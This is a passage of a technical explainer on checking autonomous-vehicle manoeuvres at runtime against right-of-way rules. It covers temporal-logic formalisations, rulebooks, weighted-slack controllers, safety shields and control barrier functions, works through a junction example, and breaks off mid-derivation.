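# Certifying autonomous-driving manoeuvres at runtime under right-of-way rules: rulebooks, safety shields, reachable sets, prediction and repair certificates

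## How a driving system checks a manoeuvre against right-of-way rules

In runtime checking, software examines each manoeuvre a driverless car is about to make and allows it only if it meets a set of safety and traffic rules. The check happens on the road, in the fraction of a second between planning and acting. Runtime checking draws on robotics, formal logic and traffic law. Right-of-way rules are among the hardest to check, because whether a car may enter a junction depends on where other road users will be a few seconds later.

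Junctions also account for a good share of accidents. Official statistics cited by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* attribute 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019 to mistakes over priority, and another 18.9% to turning, reversing, U-turns and joining traffic. There is good reason, then, to stop a car that is about to enter a junction wrongly, but what should happen next is less settled. Wang (2026) argues in *CARVE*, which proposes a remedy, that existing checkers are good at blocking a manoeuvre but poor at explaining, in a form someone else could check, what change would have made it acceptable.

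### From sensors to a veto

An automated vehicle's software runs in stages. The perception stage uses data from cameras and other sensors to list nearby objects with their positions and speeds. The prediction stage estimates a likely path for each object. The planner then chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning ahead of an approaching car, and computes a trajectory for it, which gives the vehicle's exact positions and speeds for the next few seconds. A controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

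Designers can put the rule check at several points along this chain. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, put it before any detailed trajectory exists. Their planner lists the different ways of getting past the surrounding traffic, and the check sorts them into legal and illegal. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, put a rule monitor between the planner and the controller, where it receives a finished trajectory. In their road tests the planner looked 5 seconds ahead and made a new plan every 0.2 seconds, which gives an idea of the time available for the check. Designers can also build the rules into the planner itself. A survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*,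 describes a system that disables overtaking when it recognises a no-passing zone.

A separate monitor has the advantage of working the same way with any planner, including a learned one whose inner workings nobody can read. But it also inherits every upstream mistake. If perception misses a car, the monitor won't apply any rule about that car. Manas and colleagues point out that small disturbances to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

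The ego vehicle is the automated car whose manoeuvre the software is planning and checking. A candidate manoeuvre is one that the planner has proposed but the car has not yet executed. Breaking a hard rule blocks the manoeuvre, whereas breaking a soft rule, such as a preference for gentle braking, only adds a penalty when the planner compares its options. For each hard rule, the checker computes a margin, a number that measures by how much the manoeuvre satisfies the rule and is negative if the manoeuvre violates it.

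Under Wang's convention, a manoeuvre passes if every hard-rule margin is zero or more. If any of these margins is negative, the checker vetoes the manoeuvre and the planner must find another. Lin and colleagues note that this commonly means replanning the whole trajectory from scratch.

### The German priority rule as a formula

A computer cannot apply a law that tells drivers not to endanger others until someone has defined "endanger" in metres and seconds. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, an earlier paper on motorway rules by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, describes four steps for doing this. The researchers collect a rule from statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, restate it in precise ordinary language, define the measurable elements it needs, and combine these into a logical formula. The restatement in ordinary language is important because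 it gives lawyers a version they can read and object to.

In 2022 Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff did the same for junctions. Their priority rule, R-IN4, forbids the ego vehicle to enter an intersection if it would endanger another vehicle that has the right of way. Lin and colleagues restate it as IN4. Stripped of its list of turning directions, the formula has this shape:

*At all times: if the other vehicle has priority, then either the ego vehicle does not endanger it, or the ego vehicle is not on the intersection.*

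The checker has to evaluate this separately for every other vehicle at the junction, so four approaching cars give four results.

Each traffic sign assigns a priority value to each direction of travel, and the vehicle with the higher value has the right of way. A car going straight ahead on a priority road has the value 5, and one turning off it normally has 4. The value is 3 on a road without a sign, 2 at a give-way sign and 1 at a stop sign. When two cars have equal values, the German "right before left" rule applies. A separate rule covers conflicts between a left-turning car and oncoming traffic.

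When two vehicles enter a junction from different roads, the conflict area is the part of the junction where their lanes overlap. To avoid endangerment, the other vehicle must not be due in this area within the next 1.0 second while the ego vehicle is there, and the ego vehicle must not be due within the next 0.5 seconds while the other vehicle is there. The ego vehicle can therefore go first if it clears the area more than a second before the other arrives, or go second if it waits half a second after the other has left before entering.

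While it is in the conflict area, the ego vehicle must also not make the other vehicle brake. The formula counts the ego vehicle as causing braking if it is at most 15 m ahead of the other vehicle, measured along the other vehicle's lane, and the other vehicle is slowing at 1 m/s² or more. This is a crude test of cause, because braking at that moment for an unrelated reason, such as a cat, would also trigger it.

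The paper lists all of these thresholds as user-defined parameters. The duty not to endanger comes from German traffic law and the courts, but an engineer chose the one second, and a different choice would change which manoeuvres pass. As a sanity check, the researchers ran the rules over recorded traffic at two German junctions with signs. Almost all drivers obeyed R-IN4, but only about 90% obeyed the stop-line rule, mostly because people roll slowly over the line without stopping. The R-IN4 result is some evidence that ordinary driving satisfies the formula, though two junctions are too few to establish that one second is the right figure. The formalisation also leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police officers directing traffic, and it assumes that the ego vehicle has an unobstructed view.

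### From true or false to a number

Maierhofer and colleagues wrote their rules in metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "at some point within the next second". Their monitor evaluates each rule as true or false, which is enough to veto a manoeuvre but does not distinguish a near miss from a gross violation.

Lin and colleagues use signal temporal logic (STL), a related language for describing how measured quantities behave over time. Its basic statements all have the form "this quantity is greater than zero". A speed limit of 13.9 m/s becomes "13.9 minus the car's speed is greater than zero". The quantity is 1.9 for a car doing 12 m/s, which satisfies the statement, and −1.1 for a car doing 15 m/s, which violates it. This signed value is called the statement's robustness, and it can serve as the margin of a rule.

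Robustness carries over from simple statements to whole formulas by a few fixed operations. Writing ρ for robustness:

- "not A" reverses the sign: ρ(not A) = −ρ(A)
- "A or B" takes the better value: max(ρ(A), ρ(B))
- "A and B" takes the worse value: min(ρ(A), ρ(B))
- "always A" takes the worst value of A over the period
- "at some point A" takes the best value of A over the period

In IN4, not endangering the other car is a chain of "and" conditions, so the condition that the manoeuvre meets worst sets the value. The formula also contains an "or", so a car that stays off the intersection satisfies the rule however bad the timing would have been.

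The operations compare numbers with each other, which is difficult when a rule like IN4 mixes metres, seconds and m/s². There is no natural way to decide whether −0.6 seconds is worse than −2 metres. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every basic statement on a common scale from −1 to 1. To get the score, they simulate many possible short-term futures of the ego vehicle (1,500 in their experiments) and count the share in which the statement holds. A model trained on these results then estimates the score on the road. The scores are comparable across rules, so Lin and colleagues can use them to decide what to change first, but an engineer cannot tell from a score of −0.2 how many seconds are missing.

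### A junction with 0.6 seconds missing

When only the time gap is at issue, seconds are the easier unit. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to cross a junction. Another car is 40 m from the conflict area and approaching at a steady 10 m/s, so it will arrive in 4.0 seconds. On the planner's candidate trajectory the ego vehicle leaves the conflict area after 3.6 seconds. The rule requires a gap of 1.0 second between the two events. The margin is then

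4.0 − 3.6 − 1.0 = −0.6 seconds,

and the checker vetoes the manoeuvre. There would be no collision if both cars drove as described, since the ego vehicle would be gone 0.4 seconds before the other car got there. The rule asks for more than that.

IN4 applies only if the other car has the right of way. But the German formalisation uses the same test of endangerment for a car of equal priority coming from the right, and a designer may require the same gap towards any car, so the arithmetic does not depend on the other car's priority. That priority could still greatly affect what a planner may do about the missing 0.6 seconds.

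There are several ways to make up the missing time. The ego vehicle could speed up and leave the area after 3.0 seconds, if it can do so safely and within the speed limit. It could also wait until the other car has passed. Alternatively, the other car could slow to about 8.7 m/s, so that it takes 4.6 seconds to cover its 40 m and the margin is exactly zero. A zero margin passes under Wang's convention but not under STL as Lin and colleagues write it, which requires more than zero; the two differ only in this case. Both cars could also adjust. If the ego vehicle gained 0.3 seconds, the other would only have to slow to about 9.3 m/s.

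The figure of 8.7 m/s assumes that the other car changes speed instantly. If it braked at 1 m/s², it would have to slow to about 8.4 m/s to arrive at the same moment, and it would finish braking more than 25 m before the conflict area. IN4 attributes braking to the ego vehicle only within 15 m of that area, so the formula would accept the crossing if the other driver happened to slow down early. The formula doesn't specify whether the ego vehicle may rely on the other driver to do this, or request it.

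The 4.0 seconds in the example is also a forecast, based on the assumption that the other car keeps its speed. On recorded traffic a monitor can look up when the car arrived, but on the road it has to rely on a prediction. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026), a recent rule checker, follows each action available to the ego vehicle into the near future, assumes that every other vehicle holds its current acceleration, and gives a separate verdict for each branch. In the paper's test case, a car doing 5 m/s comes to the end of its lane and has to continue in one of two others. The left lane passes because the vehicle ahead there is moving at the same speed. The right lane fails because the vehicle there is doing 2 m/s and the ego vehicle would be on course to hit it within the two-second limit. The paper states that these verdicts hold only under the assumed forecast. A check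 takes well under a millisecond, which leaves time to compute more than a verdict.

### Three meanings of "certificate"

People who want more than a verdict often ask for a certificate, and the word has at least three meanings in this area.

In regulation, certification means the official approval of a vehicle model. EU authorities test and approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, according to Sidley's law firm briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A draft regulation on approving such vehicles reached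 the Secretary-General on 28 July 2026, and the UN will treat it as adopted unless objections stop it within six months of the notice (United Nations, 2026). This kind of approval covers a type of vehicle and its maker's procedures, so it cannot establish whether a particular car may enter a particular junction at a given moment.

In control theory, a barrier certificate is a function that separates a system's safe states from its unsafe ones, together with a proof that the system, as modelled, never crosses from safe to unsafe. A related tool, the control barrier function, is used to choose inputs that keep a vehicle in the safe states. The certificate's proof covers every state in the safe set, but it need not involve right of way or what each road user should have done.

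The third kind is a record made for a single manoeuvre, such as Wang's repair certificate, which another program or a person can check afterwards. In the junction example, the certificate would list the time-gap rule as violated and give a change that makes up the 0.6 seconds. It would also state who would make that change, within what limit, and the ego vehicle's fallback if another driver was supposed to slow down and does not.

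### What should follow a veto

The margin of −0.6 seconds is more informative than a bare refusal, but it fits all the cures above equally well. It doesn't show which one the ego vehicle should take, whether any of them depends on another driver, or whether that driver could fairly be expected to help. Wang thinks a useful answer has to cover all of this, and argues that vetoes without it block many manoeuvres that human drivers would have sorted out between themselves. In Wang's comparison of existing methods, control-barrier filters and shields provide a partial certificate and the other families provide none. But Wang is proposing a competing method, and those other families were designed for different problems.

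Researchers have taken five positions on what a driving system should produce after it vetoes a manoeuvre. A rulebook ranks the rules by importance, and the car chooses the option whose violations matter least. Safety shields immediately replace the unsafe action with a safe one. Reachability methods compute everywhere that other road users could lawfully get to, keep a fail-safe trajectory ready, and repair the ego vehicle's own trajectory where they can. Prediction-based planners model how other drivers will respond and choose the ego vehicle's action accordingly. Wang's repair certificates record a bounded set of changes that would make the manoeuvre admissible. These changes may include a limited request to another driver.

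## Rulebooks: rank the violations and choose the least bad outcome

Traffic rules sometimes conflict. A car that meets an obstacle with no room left to stop must either hit it or cross a double solid line, and a checker that only blocks violations cannot help it choose. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) argue that a specification should pay particular attention to cases in which the car has to break a rule. They propose the rulebook, which they developed for the driverless cars of nuTonomy, an Aptiv company.

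### Scores, priorities and the resulting order

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. Unlike a margin, the score does not show how comfortably a manoeuvre satisfies a rule. A margin of −0.6 seconds becomes a score of 0.6, while margins of 0.1 and 5 seconds both become 0.

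The ranking of outcomes depends on how the designer scores each violation. If any speeding above a 45 km/h limit scores 1, for example, a second above the limit counts the same as ten minutes above it. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision will still brake as much as it can.

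A rulebook is a finite set of such rules ranked by a preorder. One rule may outrank another, two rules may have equal rank, or the designer may leave them incomparable. A preorder requires only that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of outcomes:

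*Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less.*

In symbols, x ≲ y if for every rule r with r(x) > r(y) there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y). If the designer ranks all the rules in a single sequence, this becomes lexicographic order, as in a dictionary. It compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. No gain in comfort can then make up for even a slight extra violation of a safety rule.

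### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate the order with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four trajectories to choose from. Trajectory *a* ends at the obstacle, *b* squeezes past it inside the lane, and *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary to leave more room. A score of 1 means the trajectory violates the rule.

| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage: do not end up behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
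| Lane keeping: do not cross the lane boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance: do not pass too close | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

Suppose blockage ranks highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and neither taking priority over the other. Trajectory *a* then comes last, because it fails on blockage and does better only on lower-ranked rules. Trajectory *c* beats *d* because they differ only in length and *c* is shorter. Trajectories *b* and *c* are incomparable, because *b* is worse on clearance, *c* is worse on lane keeping, and no higher rule separates them.

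Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it leaves the planner free where the designer has no preference. A designer with a preference can add a priority. Putting lane keeping above clearance gives the order *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* from best to worst, and the reverse priority gives *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. Censi and colleagues prove that adding such a priority never overturns a preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore set a few priorities for a whole country and let manufacturers add the rest.

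Some of these priorities are uncomfortable to choose. In one planning test, the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m away, moving slowly towards it, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed almost 13 m to stop, so it could not avoid a collision. When a single rule scored every collision by its speed, the planner swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by others. This time the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say that engineers should not settle such priorities, and call for regulation after public debate. Their production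 rulebooks had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

### A ranking is not a veto

The original 2019 definition uses "no concept of infeasibility", so a rulebook ranks manoeuvres without ruling any out. Even if every available outcome is catastrophic, the car has to do something, and the rulebook identifies the least catastrophic option.

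A rulebook ranks outcomes, but Wang's CARVE paper uses the word for a hard gate that blocks any manoeuvre with a negative margin. A designer can build such a gate from a rulebook by ruling out every outcome that scores above zero on certain rules, though the gate is an addition to the formalism. The complaint that a rulebook rules out manoeuvres without offering an alternative applies only to the gate. Suppose the ego vehicle in the junction example has already rolled too far forward to stop, and can make up only 0.3 of the missing 0.6 seconds by accelerating. A gate rejects both the original crossing and the faster one, while the ranking puts the faster one first because it reduces the violation from 0.6 to 0.3 seconds.

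An outcome includes the trajectories of the ego vehicle and all other road users in the scene. A rulebook can therefore score a joint solution in which the ego vehicle goes ahead and another car slows down a little. However, it does not record who is responsible for which change, or how much one driver may ask of another. The gap rule, for example, gives the same score whichever car made the gap.

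### From an order to a plan

The most literal way to plan with a ranked rulebook is a cascade. The planner minimises the violation of the top rule and keeps only the trajectories that reach this minimum. Among those, it minimises the violation of the next rule, and so on down the ranking. It optimises performance last. Censi and colleagues used a related technique, minimum-violation planning, which searches a graph of possible motions for the trajectory that respects the ranked rules best. A cascade with L priority levels needs L + 1 optimisations in every planning cycle, which is a lot of computation for a car that has to replan several times a second.

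*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) encodes the ranking in a single reward. Each satisfied rule adds a bonus that grows exponentially with its priority. With three rules and the paper's base of 2.01, the bonuses are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. A trajectory that satisfies only the top rule gets 8.12, so it ranks above one that satisfies only the other two, which gets 6.05. The reward also includes the average robustness of all the rules, which separates trajectories that satisfy the same ones. This average is scaled to stay between −1 and 1, so it can't overturn the order.

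The planner first compares 7,776 rough trajectories, which takes less than 0.04 seconds on a graphics processor, and then refines the best one using a smoothed version of the reward. It produces 7 to 10 plans per second but doesn't guarantee that any of them is the best possible. It also takes the future movements of other road users as given.

The bonus in the hierarchy of Veer and colleagues depends only on whether a trajectory satisfies a rule, whereas a rulebook can also score how severely the trajectory violates it. Suppose a vehicle must collide either at 8 m/s inside its lane or at 3 m/s across the lane boundary, and collision avoidance ranks above lane keeping. A rulebook that scores impact speed selects the slower collision. In the hierarchy, both trajectories fail the top rule, so it selects the faster collision because that trajectory stays in the lane.

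### W-SQP: a controller that logs what it relaxes

The most detailed recent attempt to apply a rulebook in real time comes from the truck company Torc Robotics. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (July 2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues built a controller called W-SQP. Every 0.1 seconds, it plans the next 3 seconds of motion and carries out the first 0.1 seconds of that plan. They wanted an engineer to be able to find out afterwards which rule the controller had relaxed, and by how much.

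W-SQP sorts nine families of rules into four tiers. The safety tier covers collision avoidance and the road boundary. The regulatory tier covers speed limits, traffic lights and adherence to the route. The comfort tier limits braking, jerk and sideways acceleration, and the efficiency tier covers the distance to other vehicles. Each tier has a slack at each time step, which is the amount by which the motion may overshoot that tier's rules. The penalty is the square of the slack multiplied by the tier's weight. The weights are 100,000,000 for safety, 100,000 for regulation, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard, so W-SQP can relax even collision avoidance.

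The weights differ enormously, but they only bias the controller towards the ranking. All the penalties are added into one sum, so a large enough reduction in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one. Going 0.1 m over the road-edge limit adds a penalty of 100,000,000 × 0.1², or 1,000,000. Exceeding the speed limit by about 3.2 m/s for the same time adds roughly the same penalty (100,000 × 3.2²). If the only alternative is to speed by more than that, the controller gets a lower total by going over the road-edge limit, whereas a lexicographic planner would choose to speed.

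Hajieghrary and colleagues tested W-SQP in simulation on 150 scenarios from Waymo's recorded traffic. On a workstation, the median time to compute a motion was 28 ms and the maximum was 104 ms. The maximum is this low because the solver stops after 90 ms and returns the best motion it has found so far, which happened in 11.9% of cases. Without this limit, the slowest computation took 5.74 seconds. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe the controller as a prototype that is neither hard-real-time nor formally safe.

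W-SQP scored 93.6% on sixteen safety and regulatory rules, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human drivers and about 92% for each of two simpler planners. A few rules showed real losses, including 2.9 percentage points for staying off non-traversable surfaces and 2.3 for the speed limit, mostly in the hardest scenes. The percentages count every moment of a drive, even when a rule does not apply, so they are more useful for comparing planners than for measuring safety.

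In each cycle W-SQP also logs a residual for every rule family, which is the amount by which the motion overshoots the rule, divided by the rule's threshold. The controller relaxed the route rule in about 17% of time steps, the road-edge rule in 4.9%, collision avoidance in 2.5% and the speed limit in 1.6%. The paper presents this pattern as an effect of the priority bias, which seems too generous because the route rule is in the same tier as the speed limit, and the controller relaxed the road-edge rule, one tier higher, about three times as often as the speed limit. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight. The shortfall against human drivers on the sixteen rules then grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points.

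W-SQP has no term for yielding to traffic with priority, so its log contains no priority residual that an engineer could use to explain why the car held back at a junction. Only the separate program that scores the drives has such a rule, a rough test based on the distance and speed of crossing traffic, which it places at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The controller scored 96.1% on this rule, against 95.1% for the human drivers. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute this result to other rules, such as collision avoidance, which happened to keep the car out of the way.

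### When weights reproduce the ranking

In August 2026 the same group published *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), a theory of when a weighted sum gives exactly the same answer as the cascade. The paper uses "certificate" in yet another sense. A weight certificate establishes that a particular set of weights reproduces the strict ranking for one planning problem at one moment. It does not show whether the resulting manoeuvre is admissible.

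Whether a finite weight can enforce a rule exactly depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose that breaking a rule by an amount *s* improves the rest of the objective by λ*s*. With a linear penalty *ws*, any weight *w* larger than λ makes the penalty exceed the gain, so a finite weight enforces the rule exactly. With a squared penalty *ws*², the best choice is *s* = λ/(2*w*), which shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero, because the penalty for a small enough violation is always less than the gain. W-SQP uses squared penalties, which its designers chose because they made the solver more reliable, so it can't reproduce the ranking exactly when breaking a rule would improve the rest of the objective.

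For linear penalties and convex problems, in which every local optimum is also a global one, the paper shows how to compute the full range of weights that work. Real steering is not convex, so the planner uses a simplified linear model of it in each cycle. The usual advice is to separate the weights widely, and the researchers' own default was 100:10:1. They found valid weights for eleven of fourteen types of traffic scene, but in nine of those eleven the computed weights were nearly equal, at 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1.

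However, the certificates expire quickly. In one recorded episode of following a slow car, Hajieghrary and colleagues tried to compute a certificate every 0.1 seconds and succeeded at 83 of 144 moments. The median certificate had lapsed by the next moment, and the longest lasted 0.3 seconds. The usual cause was a change in which rules were actively constraining the car, which happens constantly in traffic. They therefore propose running the weighted sum with a monitor and falling back on the full cascade when the certificate seems to have lapsed. Their monitor caught 55% of the lapses.

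### Ranking outcomes that nobody knows yet

The 2019 order compares complete outcomes, including what the other road users did, but a planner has to choose before they act. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026), one of the original rulebook researchers, points out that the classical rulebook can only judge driving after the fact. Wongpiromsarn proposed an extension in March.

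Each rule now comes with a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure turns the range of possible violations into one number, for example the average, the worst case, or the average over the worst few per cent of cases. The new score is the amount by which this number exceeds the threshold:

score = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All trajectories below the threshold count as equally good, so lower-ranking rules can be used to choose between them. The model also allows other road users' behaviour to depend on what the ego vehicle does.

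In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car drives at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. If the car slows down, a pedestrian may take this as an invitation to cross. The collision score is the square of the speed at impact.

| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Collision score if so | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
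| Brake hard, at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed, move over by 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently looks better than keeping speed in the worst case, but about eight times worse on average. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of collision, keeping speed is the best choice because it breaks no other rule. For a stricter designer, the best choice is hard braking or moving over, depending on how much deviation from the lane is acceptable. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every setting. The formalism does guarantee that any alternative that does better than the chosen trajectory on one rule carries more risk on another rule that is not lower in priority, so the planner can explain its choice by identifying that rule.

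The September follow-up, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), adds a search method that divides the space of possible trajectories into boxes and evaluates the centre of each. It uses a limit on how fast the risk can change between neighbouring trajectories to discard boxes that cannot contain the best one, then splits the rest. When time runs out, it returns the best trajectory it has found and, for each priority level, an upper limit on how much better another candidate could have been.

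The test case was a merge into a gap between two vehicles on a motorway. Avoiding collisions ranked first, limiting how hard the driver behind would have to brake second, and keeping a three-second headway third, with comfort last. The initial trajectory, planned without regard to traffic, exceeded the braking rule's threshold by 0.28 m/s², and the algorithm found one within the threshold in under a millisecond. That time excludes the simulations of how other drivers would react, which a real car would also have to run or approximate. The algorithm's guarantees depend on the accuracy of an assumed limit on how fast the risk can change, which Wongpiromsarn estimated in this test from random samples, with an added safety factor.

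### The junction under a two-rule rulebook

At the junction, the simplest useful rulebook has two rules, with the one-second gap ranked above progress. The gap rule is scored by how many seconds the gap falls short, and the progress rule by the ego vehicle's delay. Assume waiting for the other car delays the ego vehicle by 4 seconds.

| Outcome | Gap violation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle crosses as planned, other car keeps its speed | 0.6 s | 0 s |
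| Ego vehicle speeds up and clears the area after 3.0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Ego vehicle waits | 0 s | 4 s |
| Ego vehicle crosses as planned, other car slows to 8.7 m/s | 0 s | 0 s |

The two best outcomes, ranked equally, are speeding up and having the other car slow down. Waiting comes next, and the original crossing is last. The first two tie because a rulebook treats outcomes with the same scores on every rule as equivalent, even though in one of them the other car makes the whole adjustment.

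A planner that assumes the other car will keep its speed never considers the fourth outcome. If speeding up would also break the speed limit, and the designer has made the limit a hard rule, the planner chooses to wait. Its explanation is that waiting scores 0 on the gap and 4 on progress, crossing scores 0.6 on the gap and 0 on progress, and the gap outranks progress. Anyone with the scores and priorities can check that the choice follows from them, but the explanation does not mention 8.7 m/s or the other driver.

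A designer could get closer by borrowing the braking rule from the motorway example and placing it between the gap and progress. If the other car would have to brake at 1 m/s², a threshold of zero ranks this outcome below waiting, while a threshold of 1 m/s² makes the braking acceptable and the outcome shares first place again. The threshold thus limits how much the ego vehicle may impose on someone else. The same limit would apply to a driver who has the right of way and to one who has to yield, unless the designer wrote a separate rule for each. The braking would also still be a forecast, with no request to the other driver and no fallback if that driver kept going at 10 m/s.

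## Safety shields: replace the unsafe action with a safe one

A rulebook only works with a planner that can score its options rule by rule. In many recent driving systems, a neural network turns sensor data directly into steering and throttle commands, and engineers can't inspect the options it passed over. A shield works with both kinds of planner. It is a small component between the planner and the controls that checks each action just before the car carries it out and replaces only the unsafe ones.

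The best argument for shields is that nobody can test a large planner thoroughly enough. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of human driving, and assume that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean driving them again. A small component with a few explicit rules is much easier to verify, and the proof still holds after the network is retrained. If the shield intervenes only when necessary, the car also keeps whatever skill the network has learned.

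### A game against the surroundings

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted an earlier enforcement method to programs that learn by trial and error. The shield needs both safety rules, written in temporal logic, and an abstract model, which is a coarse description of everything the surroundings might do next. The model must include all behaviour that happens in reality, though it may also include behaviour that never does.

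An algorithm combines the rules and the model into a game. In each round the surroundings make a move, such as another car speeding up, and the ego vehicle responds with an action. The ego vehicle loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm starts with the set of all safe states and deletes every state in which the surroundings can make a move that forces the ego vehicle out of the set, whichever action it takes. Each deletion can make other states fail the same test, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the ego vehicle can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the surroundings do.

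All of this happens before the car drives anywhere. On the road, the shield only has to look up whether the proposed action leads to a state in the winning region. If it doesn't, the shield substitutes an action that does.

The paper's water tank example shows why a shield often acts before anything is wrong. The tank holds 100 litres, water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because another 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close. A driving shield has to brake well before a junction for the same reason.

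Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the surroundings, as modelled, could then make a violation unavoidable. A coarse model includes more possible behaviour of the surroundings, so the shield blocks more actions. The guarantee holds only while the real surroundings behave in ways the model includes.

The method specifies when to block an action far more carefully than what to replace it with. In the formal definition, the replacement is "arbitrary but fixed", so any action that stays in the winning region will do. Alshiekh and colleagues offer a better option, in which the planner submits a ranked list and the shield picks the first safe action on it. They also describe a version in which the shield gives the planner a list of safe actions to choose from.

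In their driving test, a simulated car learned to circle a block without hitting the walls. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The car never crashed with the shield, but without it the car was still crashing at the end of training. There was no other traffic, so the test gives little evidence about how the shield would perform at junctions.

### Two cars approaching a crossing

The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) built a shield for two cars approaching the same crossing in the driving simulator CARLA. A state consists of each car's distance from the crossing, in steps of 2 m up to 100 m, and its speed, in steps of 1 m/s up to 20 m/s. That gives about 1.1 million states. Every half second, each car can accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² or coast. The shield replaces an unsafe action with the most conservative safe one, and braking is the most conservative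 of the three.

The thesis also deals with late sensor data. If the other car's last known position is a second old, the shield has to allow for every place the car could have reached since. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds without delay and 167 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds. With longer delays, the shield stepped in earlier and often switched on and off within one approach, because the behaviour it was guarding against repeatedly didn't happen.

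The shield prevented every collision in the tests, although rounding errors occasionally put the system in a state for which it had no safe strategy. Cano Córdoba warns that planning for the worst case may make a car so cautious that users lose trust in it, and questions whether this type of shield is viable. The model also has no variable for right of way, so the shield would brake in the same way whether the ego vehicle had to yield or had priority.

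### Barrier functions: the smallest sufficient correction

A game needs a finite list of states and actions, whereas braking and steering are continuous. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, work with continuous quantities directly. They describe safety by a function *h* of the car's state *x*, which is zero or more when the state is safe. The control input *u* must then satisfy

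ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the limit, *h* may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that starts safe and always meets this condition therefore stays safe.

To turn the condition into a filter, an engineer looks for the input closest to the planned one:

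minimise ½(u − u_plan)² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues use this form to keep a car in its lane. For cruise control they use a related form that treats reaching the driver's chosen speed as a soft goal and keeping a safe distance as a hard constraint.

Their distance rule comes from the driving-school advice to keep "half the speedometer": half the speed in km/h, read as metres. In m/s this is 1.8 times the speed, so *h* = *D* − 1.8*v*, where *D* is the distance to the car in front. Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car doing 16 m/s. Then *h* = 40 − 36 = 4 m, and the distance is still legal. It is shrinking by 4 m every second, however, and accelerating at *a* would reduce *h* by a further 1.8*a*. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

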